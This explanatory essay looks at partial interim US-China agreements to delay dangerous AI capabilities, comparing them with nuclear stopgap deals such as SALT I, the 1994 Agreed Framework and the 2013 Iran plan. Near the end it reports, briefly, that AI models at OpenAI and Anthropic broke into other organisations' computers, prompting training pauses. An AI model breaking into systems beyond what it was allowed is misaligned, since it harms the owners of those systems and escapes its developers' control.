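# Partial interim agreements to delay dangerous AI capabilities

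## What a partial interim agreement on AI would be

A partial interim agreement on artificial intelligence is a deal between governments to delay one dangerous step in AI development for a limited time while they work on a fuller settlement. Writers mostly imagine it between the United States and China, which lead the field. The deal is partial because it covers only some capabilities, activities or countries, and interim because it expires on a set date or because its parties intend to replace it. The United States and China have signed no such agreement. In September 2026, just before a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, Campbell (2026) wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but that narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks might be possible.

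### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same system can write code, answer medical questions and draft a contract. People agree on this idea but not on where the frontier begins. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, defines frontier AI as "particularly capable general-purpose AI". The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written largely by Chinese institutions, also defines it by capability, but includes specialised systems and sets no numerical threshold, because the boundary moves with the technology and the conditions of use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, counts any system no more than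 a year behind the best on a broad range of general tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a model only if it outperforms all others that have been in wide use for at least twelve months.

Relative definitions like these suit a regulator who has to keep up with an advancing field, but an agreement to halt frontier progress needs a fixed threshold. Once progress has stopped for more than a year, hardly any model can outperform those already in use for twelve months, so the Forum's category is nearly empty. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that, under a threshold tied to time, a slowdown in capability scores could leave very few systems in scope.

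A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which governments treat an AI system as dangerous enough to need restraint. Examples include being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, or to run an AI research project with nobody directing it. It is hard to measure whether a system has reached a threshold. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) report in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals, that changing the wording of a test can shift a system's score significantly, and that nobody yet knows how to build tests that are valid, reliable and comprehensive.

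Most of the proposals therefore limit a measurable proxy for the ability itself. The usual proxy is compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run AI, often counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The European Union's AI Act, for instance, singles out general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Compute is a practical thing to limit because it requires chips, buildings and electricity, which outsiders can find and measure. But it is only loosely linked to ability, which causes much of the difficulty of designing a deal.

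In a freeze, all parties stop advancing a capability covered by the agreement but continue other work, including safety research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models such a freeze between two rival countries. Existing systems stay in use and nobody has to surrender a data centre, which makes a freeze easier to accept than disarmament, but also much quicker to undo.

### Partial in what, interim until when

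A partial deal can cover only some capabilities. For example, governments might freeze AI systems that break into computer networks without human help, but not restrict medical or translation systems. A deal can also cover only some activities, such as by banning training runs above a set amount of compute while letting companies sell and run the models they already have. Or it can bind only some of the countries able to build dangerous systems, as a deal between the US and China would if no other government joined.

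Leaving countries out limits how long the deal can be useful. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in California. Scher and colleagues expect that a US-Chinese halt without global enforcement would last only until the next closest developer caught up, likely in a couple of years. That rules out a two-party deal as a permanent settlement, but a couple of years may be enough for an interim one.

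In one sense, a deal is interim if it expires on a fixed date. The United States and China might ban training above an agreed amount of compute for eighteen months, after which the ban would lapse unless they renewed it. The best-known proposal with a fixed term came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. As *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) recounts, its open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. "Plan A", a proposal by the AI Futures Project that Gan examines, includes a much longer pause, from 2035 to 2040.

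A deal can also be interim because it requires the parties to negotiate a successor. Two governments might freeze one capability now and agree to start talks within six months on a permanent inspection system, keeping the freeze in place while they talk. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends combining an expiry date with a successor arrangement. The parties set a fixed period and found a new organisation at its start. When the period ends, that organisation specifies the conditions under which AI development can safely continue. Finke says a time limit alone could serve as a stopgap while someone works out better conditions.

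A partial interim agreement is much more limited than a treaty to halt superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. MIRI's draft of such a treaty would restrict AI training, research and chips worldwide until superintelligence can be built safely, which could take decades.

A company's own safety policy also differs because it restrains only one firm, by that firm's choice. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a "Frontier AI Safety Framework" in 2025. They typically consist of if-then commitments, under which the company adds a given safeguard if a model reaches a given level of ability. Most such efforts remain voluntary. A firm that fears a rival can rewrite its framework, and the framework gives no foreign government a right to check whether the firm follows it.

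Talks between governments may produce no limits on AI, as the September 2026 summit between Xi and Trump shows. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* lists an "incident line" for AI emergencies and a promise to meet again among the summit's results, and finds no willingness on either side to slow down. An emergency line may well prevent a war by misunderstanding, but it doesn't restrict what laboratories can train.

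### Why settle for half a measure

The usual argument for a partial deal is that it gives people time, first of all for safety research. In Gan's model, danger comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows, and from having a system of a given ability in use. A freeze removes the first danger for as long as it lasts. The second remains, because systems at the frozen level of ability stay in use, but it shrinks as researchers learn more. With the numbers Gan chose, a year of safety research at the ordinary rate cuts the danger at every later level of ability to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise have been. The figure only illustrates the mechanism, because Gan fitted the rate of learning to a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how fast safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe.

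The time would also go into verification, which means checking that the other side keeps its word. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that the necessary tools need substantial time for testing and installation, and that some of the work has to happen in sequence, so extra money cannot speed it up. If governments begin only after a disaster, they may not have that time. MIRI's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), similarly puts a short-term pause before a longer moratorium, because the systems needed for the moratorium will not be ready on the first day.

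A deal meant to give inspectors time to build their tools already needs inspection on the day it starts. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, rejects any deal on this ground. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he told Fox News, as the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports. The first deal can avoid this problem only if it limits something that each government can already observe well enough with satellites, chip records, spies and a few inspectors. Poor verification is therefore a reason to pick a narrow first limit, but it also restricts which narrow limits are worth picking.

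The remaining argument is political. Scher and colleagues concede that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. A smaller deal would require less concern, though how much less is uncertain, and the evidence from autumn 2026 is modestly encouraging at best. Before the summit, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that even a formal agreement or consensus might be near impossible. She said the two leaders need only acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries, a step she thought achievable but one well short of a freeze.

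One objection to a partial agreement is that it creates false assurance. If two presidents sign a limit on training compute, the public may conclude that somebody has dealt with AI while the danger keeps growing in ways the deal doesn't cover. Finke points out that a cap on training compute would not pause AI progress even if governments set it below what developers now commonly use, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the systems. Developers who expect the deal to lapse could also spend its last months preparing to speed up. Signing the deal may use up political will too, because leaders have limited attention for any one issue and opponents of a stronger treaty can reply that a treaty already exists.

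The part about political will is the weaker half of the objection, because it assumes that governments can save political will for later. The aftermath of the 2023 letter suggests that public support left unused does not carry over to a better agreement. About 60 percent of poll respondents supported the six-month pause, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, but no pause followed. By 2025, according to an estimate cited in MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold that GPT-4 was the first to pass.

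Defenders of partial deals also reply that arms control has usually advanced in stages. Even Scher and colleagues, who want a complete halt and doubt that a five-year pause would be enough, make this argument. They prefer a staged approach because it resembles the way past arms agreements came about and lets governments act before there is enough political will for a full agreement. In MIRI's sketch of the sequence, the two countries first promise not to use AI for such things as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each begins to track its own chips. They then open secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs. After that, they negotiate limits they can verify, and other countries join.

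The reply works only if each stage makes the next one easier. A register of chips, a body of trained inspectors or a habit of giving notice outlasts the deal that created it, so later negotiators can build on it. A promise alone gives them nothing to build on, so the objection holds against agreements that consist only of promises. It also holds against any deal whose signatories present it as the solution. Governments can weaken the objection by stating publicly what their agreement doesn't cover, though politicians seldom point out gaps in a treaty they have just signed.

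### Three tests

A proposed deal can be judged on three separate questions: whether it can be reached, whether it will be kept, and whether it will delay the danger. A proposal can do well on one and fail another. Governments could easily make and keep a promise not to train a model a thousand times larger than anyone can afford, but it would delay nothing. A worldwide halt might delay the danger for decades, but no government is offering to sign one. Without inspections, a secret laboratory could undermine a pledge that both leaders had signed in good faith.

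Gan models a country's willingness to enter an agreement and its temptation to advance in secret as separate conditions. In the model, even where both countries would gain from a pause and monitoring would deter cheating, racing by both is still a stable outcome, so they may never sign an agreement that would have held.

The length of a freeze is a poor measure of the delay it produces. In Gan's example, AI running at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Installed computing power keeps growing during a freeze, so progress afterwards is faster than it would have been. Gan's equations imply that a twelve-month freeze at the very start of that period moves its end from month 18 to about month 23, which gives safety researchers working at ordinary effort only about five extra months of work. A freeze of the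 same length that begins later in the period produces a longer delay. The numbers are assumptions, but the effect will appear wherever companies keep adding chips during a freeze.

### An invented example

The following case is the author's illustration. No government has proposed it.

Suppose the United States and China agree to freeze automated AI research, in which AI systems do AI research and development without human direction. Scher and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI and, within months or a few years, produce systems far beyond human ability. Freezing this one capability might therefore hold back several dangers that would follow from it. The agreement is partial because it binds only two countries and lets companies keep improving and selling AI for other purposes. It is interim because both governments say they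 want something more durable later.

So far the two governments have agreed on an idea and on none of its terms. Their negotiators still have to settle:

- what exactly is frozen, and which measurable proxy stands in for "research without human direction";
- how long the freeze lasts;
- how each side checks the other, and what it may do if it suspects cheating;
- how each country approves the deal at home, and whether the result binds in law;
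- who will oppose it in Washington, in Beijing and in the companies, and what would keep it alive against them;
- how it ends, whether by expiry, renewal, replacement or one side walking out.

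## How earlier interim arms agreements fared

Governments have tried stopgap limits before, mostly on nuclear weapons. Three nuclear powers stopped testing in 1958 without a signed agreement, and five years later they signed a treaty banning some kinds of test. The United States and the Soviet Union froze their missile launchers for five years in 1972. North Korea shut down its reactors in 1994 in return for oil and the promise of new reactors, and Iran halted parts of its nuclear programme in 2014 in return for relief from sanctions. Each deal restricted one step while diplomats sought a broader agreement, and each left some related activity unrestricted.

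### The halt to nuclear tests, 1958–63

By 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all exploded hydrogen bombs, and fallout from the tests was turning up in milk. That March the Soviet Union announced a halt to its testing, just after finishing a series of tests. Experts from both blocs met in Geneva over the summer and concluded that about 180 monitoring posts around the world could detect most explosions down to about five kilotons. President Eisenhower then offered to stop American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would open, and to renew the halt year by year if the talks made progress. Britain did the same. The Soviet Union fired two more tests in the first days of November and then stopped as well.

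The halt covered all types of tests, making it broader than the treaty that followed, but it consisted only of parallel announcements. Nobody built the monitoring posts, so each government relied on its own seismographs and on aircraft that sampled the air for fallout. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. He did not resume testing. France, which had not promised to stop testing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

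In late August 1961, with Berlin newly divided, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it did so on 1 September. By the end of October it had detonated a bomb of about 50 megatons, still the largest ever. A test series on that scale takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have been preparing while their diplomats were still negotiating. The United States responded with an underground test within about two weeks but needed until April 1962 to resume atmospheric tests.

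The three powers had gone almost 34 months without a test, but their weapons programmes probably lost less time than that. American scientists spent part of the halt on a few dozen experiments with a nuclear yield smaller than a pound of explosive, which Washington did not count as tests. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year, so the laboratories evidently caught up on much of the postponed work.

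Underground tests were the main obstacle to a permanent ban on nuclear testing. A small one can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year, and the Soviet Union was offering three. The negotiators set the problem aside. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963, prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each side could detect violations from a distance. It permits underground tests as long as no radioactive debris spreads beyond the testing country's borders.

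The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty has no expiry date and is interim only in that it states the aim of ending all nuclear tests. A treaty banning all tests opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force. President Kennedy promised a vigorous underground testing programme to win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the United States tested more often in the ten years after the 1963 treaty than in the ten years before it. The treaty did end most of the fallout, although France went on testing in the open air until 1974 and China until 1980.

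### The launcher freeze of 1972

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union began in 1969. The Soviet side wanted to discuss only defences against missiles, while the American side insisted on at least beginning to limit the missiles themselves. The deadlock lasted until May 1971, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) (SALT II)*. A year later, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences and had no end date, and the five-year *Interim Agreement* (1972), which a commentary printed with the text describes as "essentially a holding action".

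The agreement barred both sides from starting to build new fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July 1972. The United States had 1,054 of these launchers and the Soviet Union an estimated 1,618, counting those under construction. The ceilings for submarine missile launchers were 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, and each side had to dismantle older launchers one for one to reach its ceiling. The Soviet limits were higher because the United States had more warheads and more accurate missiles.

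The two governments checked each other's compliance by "national technical means", chiefly satellites. They promised not to interfere with those means or deliberately hide things from them, and a joint commission dealt with questions. Satellites worked well for checking this limit because missile silos are large, fixed and slow to build.

The deal also did not cover bombers or the number of warheads, as the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* points out. Nor did it cover ICBMs on mobile launchers, which the Americans wanted to ban because satellites would have trouble counting them. When the Soviet side refused, the US delegation issued a statement that it would regard such missiles as inconsistent with the agreement's aims. It issued a similar statement when the two sides could not agree on what counts as a "heavy" missile. The Soviet Union had not signed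 that statement, and it later fielded the SS-19, which was well above the size the Americans had named, without violating the agreement's text.

The most important omission was the MIRV, or multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, which lets one missile send several warheads to different targets. MIRVs make a nuclear balance less stable because a few missiles can destroy many of the other side's silos, giving a large advantage to whoever fires first. Gerard Smith, director of the US arms control agency, warned in 1969 that leaving some weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

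His superiors wanted those channels open. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, shows from American archives that Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger hoped to regain superiority with MIRVs, which the United States had begun testing in 1968. In 1970 they proposed a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs, but they demanded on-site inspections and left production unrestricted, so that Moscow was sure to refuse. Kissinger's scientific advisers thought US intelligence could monitor a ban without inspectors. By that summer the United States had finished its tests, so a test ban would have constrained only the Soviet Union.

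The American lead in warheads did not last. In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy wrote to Ronald Reagan that the permitted American missiles carried about 5,900 warheads against 3,700 Soviet ones. In March 1973 Kissinger told his chief negotiator that without limits on Soviet MIRVs the United States would have "an unbelievable strategic problem". The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in 1973 and deploying them in 1974, and then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. Kieninger finds that by 1974 the Americans had little left to offer in exchange for Soviet restraint.

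Three US presidents sought a successor to the 1972 SALT I freeze on missile launchers, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian. The freeze expired in October 1977 without one, and the US and Soviet governments both said they would keep observing it. They signed SALT II in 1979, but it never entered into force. The US delegation had warned in 1972 that failure to reach a fuller agreement within five years could be grounds for leaving the ABM Treaty, but the United States stayed in the treaty when the five years ended.

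The Federation of American Scientists' *SALT 1* reports that the Soviet Union was deploying about 200 ICBMs a year during the negotiations. Had it continued at that rate for another five years, it would have added about 1,000 launchers that the freeze ruled out. That is an upper limit on what the freeze prevented, because Soviet planners may have been close to the number they wanted. The freeze did not stop any American buildup, because the United States had not added a strategic missile launcher since 1967.

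### The North Korean freeze of 1994

North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon that made plutonium, the material for one kind of nuclear bomb, and was building two larger reactors. In October 1994, after a confrontation that came close to war, it signed the Agreed Framework with the United States. The facilities frozen under the agreement included all three reactors and an unfinished plant for separating plutonium from used fuel, according to KEDO, the international consortium that was to build replacement reactors.

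In return, the United States undertook to arrange two light-water reactors, a type less useful for making bomb material, with a target date of 2003. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, North Korea would also receive 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was finished, as well as formal assurances against an American nuclear attack. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, monitored the frozen sites while technicians sealed the used fuel in cans. A full accounting of the plutonium North Korea had already made and the dismantling of the old reactors were scheduled for later. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* notes that inspections to account for all nuclear material would follow only "eventually".

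The freeze on the listed sites held for about eight years. During that time North Korea also worked, with Pakistani help, on enriching uranium, a separate route to a bomb. American officials confronted it about this in October 2002, and the following month the consortium's members stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and restarted the small reactor in January 2003, according to *North Korean Nuclear Facilities After the Agreed Framework* (Braun, Hecker and colleagues, 2016). That April it told American officials that it had a nuclear deterrent, and in 2006 it tested a bomb. The consortium never finished the light-water reactors.

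How much plutonium the freeze prevented depends on whether North Korea could have completed the two larger reactors. The small reactor made about 6 kilograms a year, enough for roughly one bomb. Hecker, Lee and Braun estimate in *North Korea's Choice* that the larger pair could have made about 300 kilograms a year. The Nautilus Institute's *Solving the North Korean Nuclear Puzzle* assumes that all three would have been running by about 2000, with a combined output of 210 to 280 kilograms a year. At 5 kilograms a bomb, the lower figure is enough for about 40 bombs a year.

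That calculation somewhat overstates the deal's effect, because North Korea's economy collapsed in the 1990s and the country might never have completed the large reactors or kept them running. Even so, the freeze caused a real delay, since without it North Korea could have refuelled the small reactor and separated the plutonium in the fuel it had already unloaded. Work on the two larger reactors never resumed in earnest, even after the deal ended.

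### The Iranian interim deal of 2013

Iran's programme centred on uranium. Natural uranium contains under one percent of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share to between 3 and 5 percent for ordinary power reactors and to about 90 percent for weapons. Enriching natural uranium to 20 percent takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90 percent, so a stock of 20 percent material alarmed other governments.

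Breakout is a secret or open dash past an agreed limit by one party. In Iran's case, officials measured it as breakout time, which is how long Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, about 25 kilograms, once it decided to do so. This doesn't include the time to build a working weapon. In October 2013 a senior US official told the Senate that Iran would need as much as a year to produce a bomb. The Congressional Research Service puts the time for the uranium alone at two to three months at that point. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* lists assumptions that breakout estimates depend on, including how fast Iran could install more centrifuges and how much uranium it would waste.

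In November 2013 Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) agreed on the *Joint Plan of Action* (2013). It would last six months, renewable by mutual consent, and the parties aimed to settle a final agreement within a year. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 percent. It diluted half of its stock of 20 percent enriched uranium and converted the rest into a form harder to enrich further. It also promised not to install more centrifuges, start up idle ones or open new enrichment sites, and to stop work on a reactor at Arak that could have made plutonium. Inspectors gained daily access to the two enrichment plants and, for the first time, access to the workshops where Iran assembled centrifuges.

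The six powers gave Iran limited relief and kept their main sanctions, which preserved most of their leverage. They let Iran go on selling about a million barrels of oil a day, released some of its frozen oil revenue in instalments, suspended sanctions on petrochemicals, gold and cars, and promised no new nuclear sanctions. Some of the instalments depended on Iran finishing particular steps, which gave it a reason to finish them on time.

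The one compliance problem that stood out came in November 2014, when the IAEA noticed that Iran had fed uranium gas into a new centrifuge model, the IR-5. Iran argued that the research exemption allowed this, and the United States called the text ambiguous. The Arms Control Association says Iran stopped, and takes the episode as a sign that both sides wanted the deal to survive.

The negotiators missed their deadline and extended the deal in July 2014 and again that November. They concluded the final agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), in July 2015. The interim limits, originally set for six months, stayed in place for two years, until the JCPOA took effect in January 2016.

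Over those two years, the interim restrictions kept Iran's breakout time from shrinking but did not lengthen it by the official measure. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA* puts it at two to three months under the restrictions, the same as the 2013 estimate. At Natanz, the larger plant, Iran had about 9,200 basic centrifuges running and another 6,200 installed but idle. Switching those on would have raised the number running there by about two-thirds. The deal also eliminated Iran's 209 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20 percent, which was not far short of the amount needed for a bomb after further enrichment.

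The final agreement brought the large change. The White House's *JCPOA What You Need to Know* forecast a breakout time of at least a year for the first ten years and a 98 percent cut in the stock of enriched uranium. American intelligence confirmed the estimate of about a year in January 2019. Donald Trump had taken the United States out of the agreement in May 2018 and restored sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the limits in mid-2019. By December 2020 breakout time was down to three or four months, according to the Arms Control Association (2021). The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) gives official estimates of as little as one week in March 2022 and probably less than a week in May 2025. Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025 and again in February 2026.

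State Department officials estimated that a return to the 2015 limits would have restored less than the full year of breakout time, because Iranian engineers had learned to run better centrifuges. *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that Iran could dilute its uranium or remove centrifuges, but its engineers would keep the knowledge.

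### The four cases side by side

| | Test halt (1958) and Partial Test Ban (1963) | SALT I Interim Agreement (1972) | Agreed Framework (1994) | Joint Plan of Action (2013) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the parties froze** | All tests; from 1963, tests in the air, in space and under water | Numbers of ICBM and submarine missile launchers | Plutonium reactors and the separation plant | Enrichment above 5 percent, new centrifuges, the Arak reactor |
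| **Planned length** | One year, renewable; the treaty has no end date | Five years | No end date; new reactors due by 2003 | Six months, renewable |
| **Actual length** | Almost 34 months; the treaty remains in force | Five years, then informal observance | About eight years | Two years |
| **What each side received** | A matching halt by the other, and less fallout | Limits on the other's launchers, alongside the ABM Treaty | North Korea: oil, promised reactors, security assurances. United States: a halt to plutonium production | Iran: limited sanctions relief. Six powers: a halt to growth and closer inspection |
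| **Checks** | Each side's own seismographs and air samples | Satellites and a joint commission | IAEA inspectors at the frozen sites | Daily IAEA access and a joint commission |
| **End or successor** | Soviet tests in September 1961, then the partial treaty | Expiry in 1977; SALT II never entered into force | Oil stopped and inspectors expelled in late 2002 | The JCPOA, in effect from January 2016 |
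| **Best estimate of the delay** | Under 34 months for the halt; little for weapons development from the treaty | At most about 1,000 Soviet launchers; none for MIRVs | About eight years without new plutonium; two large reactors never finished | Two years without growth; breakout time steady at two to three months |

### Where the effort went

Critics of partial deals suspect that work moves into whatever the deal leaves out. All four cases contain something that looks like this, but the critics are right only if the deal caused the uncovered activity to grow.

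The clearest support comes from nuclear testing. After the 1963 test ban treaty, its three original signatories could test only underground. More than 1,500 of the roughly 2,050 nuclear tests in history were underground. The United States had begun testing underground in the 1950s, but the treaty banned the alternatives, and Kennedy's promise to the military guaranteed funding for underground tests.

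The OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, an official Pentagon history, concludes that SALT I's freeze on missile launchers made the arms race worse by leaving MIRVs (multiple warheads on a single missile) unrestricted and explicitly permitting modernisation. Yet American engineers were testing MIRVs four years before the freeze, and Nixon and Kissinger wanted them with or without a deal, so the freeze protected an American programme that already existed. It also had a benefit that critics tend to leave out. Although it didn't cap warheads, it limited how many missiles could carry them. If the Soviet Union had kept adding launchers and then fitted them with MIRVs, its warhead count would have risen even faster.

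North Korea did work on uranium enrichment, which the freeze at Yongbyon did not cover, but the size and timing of that work remain uncertain. The CIA judged in November 2002 that North Korea had continued its weapons programme despite the freeze, and said that it had suspected work on enrichment for several years. It is hard to tell whether the freeze caused that work, because a government that wanted bombs would have had reasons to pursue both plutonium and enriched uranium anyway. The Agreed Framework did address enrichment indirectly, by committing North Korea to take steps towards carrying out an earlier declaration in which it and South Korea had both renounced enrichment. The gap was mainly in inspection, since nobody had the right to look for centrifuges beyond the frozen sites.

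Of the four agreements, the Iranian interim deal shows the least shift of effort into activities it did not restrict. It let Iran continue its existing research, and Iran kept testing advanced centrifuges through 2014 and 2015, but these tests continued work already under way and inspectors could see them. The deal covered both the uranium and plutonium routes, as well as the workshops that supplied the centrifuges, so Iran had fewer unrestricted activities to turn to. The deal's short duration may also explain part of the result, because Iran had little reason to start a large new project during talks that could end within months.

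The cases support a narrower claim than the critics make, which is that effort moves most readily into a related activity that serves the same purpose, that a party has already begun, and that is closed to inspectors. American negotiators knew about both underground tests and MIRVs when they left them out. They could have estimated in advance the harm each omission would do, as Smith did.

### Flawed designs or broken promises

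Two of these deals ended with the parties blaming each other. Some people still say the agreements were too narrow or too short to work, while others say they worked until a government abandoned them.

The case against the design of the 1994 Agreed Framework with North Korea is that it covered only plutonium and put off the hardest tasks. The used fuel stayed in the country, inspectors had to wait for a full accounting, and North Korea received oil from the start. *Critical Analysis of the 1994 Agreed Framework* (2002) stresses how narrow the immediate aim was. When its author asked the American ambassador Thomas Hubbard in December 2001 whether the agreement was achieving its purpose, Hubbard answered that it was designed to freeze the existing programme and had done so.

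Those who blame abandonment point out that the United States was slow to keep its side. The oil sometimes arrived late, Congress refused to pay for the reactors, and workers did not pour the first concrete until August 2002, though the project was due to finish the following year. When the oil stopped, North Korea resumed the same activity that the deal had held back. The CIA had said that month that the canned fuel alone contained enough plutonium for several more weapons. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Beyond the Agreed Framework* (2002) projected 7 to 11 plutonium bombs by late 2003 if North Korea left the freeze, but no uranium weapons before 2004.

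The comparison favours the abandonment view on one important point. In 2002 the frozen activity was still more dangerous than the secret enrichment, so ending the freeze because of the enrichment allowed the more dangerous activity to resume. This doesn't excuse the enrichment. The deal's design was also at fault, because it had no procedure for dealing with a suspected violation outside the listed sites, which left Washington with poor choices.

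The interim agreement with Iran ended as planned, and the argument is about the 2015 agreement. Trump's main complaints were that its limits would expire and that it left out missiles. The complaint about expiry has some basis. The Congressional Research Service notes that breakout time would have begun to fall once the limits on enrichment lapsed, and the first of those limits were due to expire in January 2026. Defenders answer that inspectors were confirming Iran's compliance when the United States left, and that the fall in breakout time from a year to about a week followed the withdrawal.

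The defenders are right about the timing. The expiry dates did not cause what happened from 2019 onwards, whatever they would have done in 2026. But a critic can fairly reply that durability is part of an agreement's design, and that this one was not durable if a single new president could leave it within three years of its signature. Joe Biden later tried to bring both countries back to the agreement. By the last months of his term, his officials said they were "far away" from even returning to talks, according to ABC11's *What was in the Iran nuclear deal*.

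### How far the lessons carry over to AI

Four cases cannot show how often interim deals succeed. All four are famous, partly because of their loopholes, and none is a negotiation that failed before producing an agreement. Every estimate of the delay also depends on a guess about what the other side would have built without the deal. Several of these estimates come from governments with a stake in the deals. The White House, for example, was campaigning for the 2015 agreement when it published its breakout figures.

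North Korea and Iran accepted inspection from stronger powers in exchange for oil, money or relief from sanctions. A deal between the United States and China would look more like the test halt or SALT I, in which two rivals accepted similar limits and neither let foreign inspectors in.

An interim agreement on AI would be harder to sustain than even those earlier ones because AI advances faster. The Iranian talks ran almost eight months past their one-year target, but the delay was tolerable because Iran added no working centrifuges to its enrichment plants in the meantime. Finke puts the American lead over China in AI at about seven months. If one side secretly kept working through a similar overrun, the lead could vanish or double before the negotiators finished. Finke also expects governments to change their minds about the risks and benefits of AI more quickly than in other policy areas,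 which makes a long commitment harder to keep.

Private companies do much of the work in AI, whereas governments ran all of the nuclear programmes above. Nixon could decide himself whether to stop MIRVs, but an American president who agreed to freeze an AI capability would have to restrain several firms whose income depends on advancing it. Finke expects companies with money at stake to push hard to satisfy any condition for loosening the limits, whatever its purpose. They would presumably look just as hard for work the agreement still permits, and a company can reassign its researchers much faster than a defence ministry can develop a new missile.

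A trained AI model is also a set of files that can be copied, so deleting one copy doesn't prove that no others exist. By contrast, inspectors could watch Iran dilute its 20 percent uranium and be sure that the material no longer existed in that form. AI also has no equivalent of North Korea's unfinished reactors, which decayed during the freeze, because computer chips that stop one kind of work can do another and switch back within hours. The closest parallel is the knowledge that Iranian engineers gained after 2019, which no later limit could take away. A research method discovered during an AI freeze would also last, and it could be shared by email, unlike an engineer's experience with centrifuges.

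Companies shifting effort to work that an agreement doesn't cover may therefore be a bigger problem for AI than the equivalent shift was for nuclear weapons. The author's hypothetical freeze on automated AI research, for example, would still allow companies to use AI systems that do nearly all of the research while a person approves each step. It would also allow human researchers to look for more efficient training methods. Both activities serve the same purpose as the frozen one, companies have already begun them, and they take place in offices and data centres that no foreign inspector can enter.

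## What governments and AI companies committed to in 2026

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither promised to hold back an AI capability. According to the American account, their leaders also agreed in November that humans should take part in major military decisions. The only known halts in AI development were by companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, each stopped some of their training for days or weeks after their models had broken into other organisations' computers. No rival had promised either company that it would do the same, and Anthropic had withdrawn a standing pledge to pause earlier in the year.

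### The dialogue and the incident channel

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, the US and China set up what the White House called the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits. They also agreed to open a communication channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI of any kind. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The dialogue's name therefore doesn't mean that the talks concern superintelligence in MIRI's narrower sense.

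The Chinese account agrees on the main points. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, both governments announced the channel, though the Chinese statement was only one page long and had few details. The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) reports that Beijing calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Such differences in wording are harmless while the two sides are only talking, but they would matter in a written limit, because a ban on advancing "super intelligence" could cover nearly all AI work or only systems that nobody has built.

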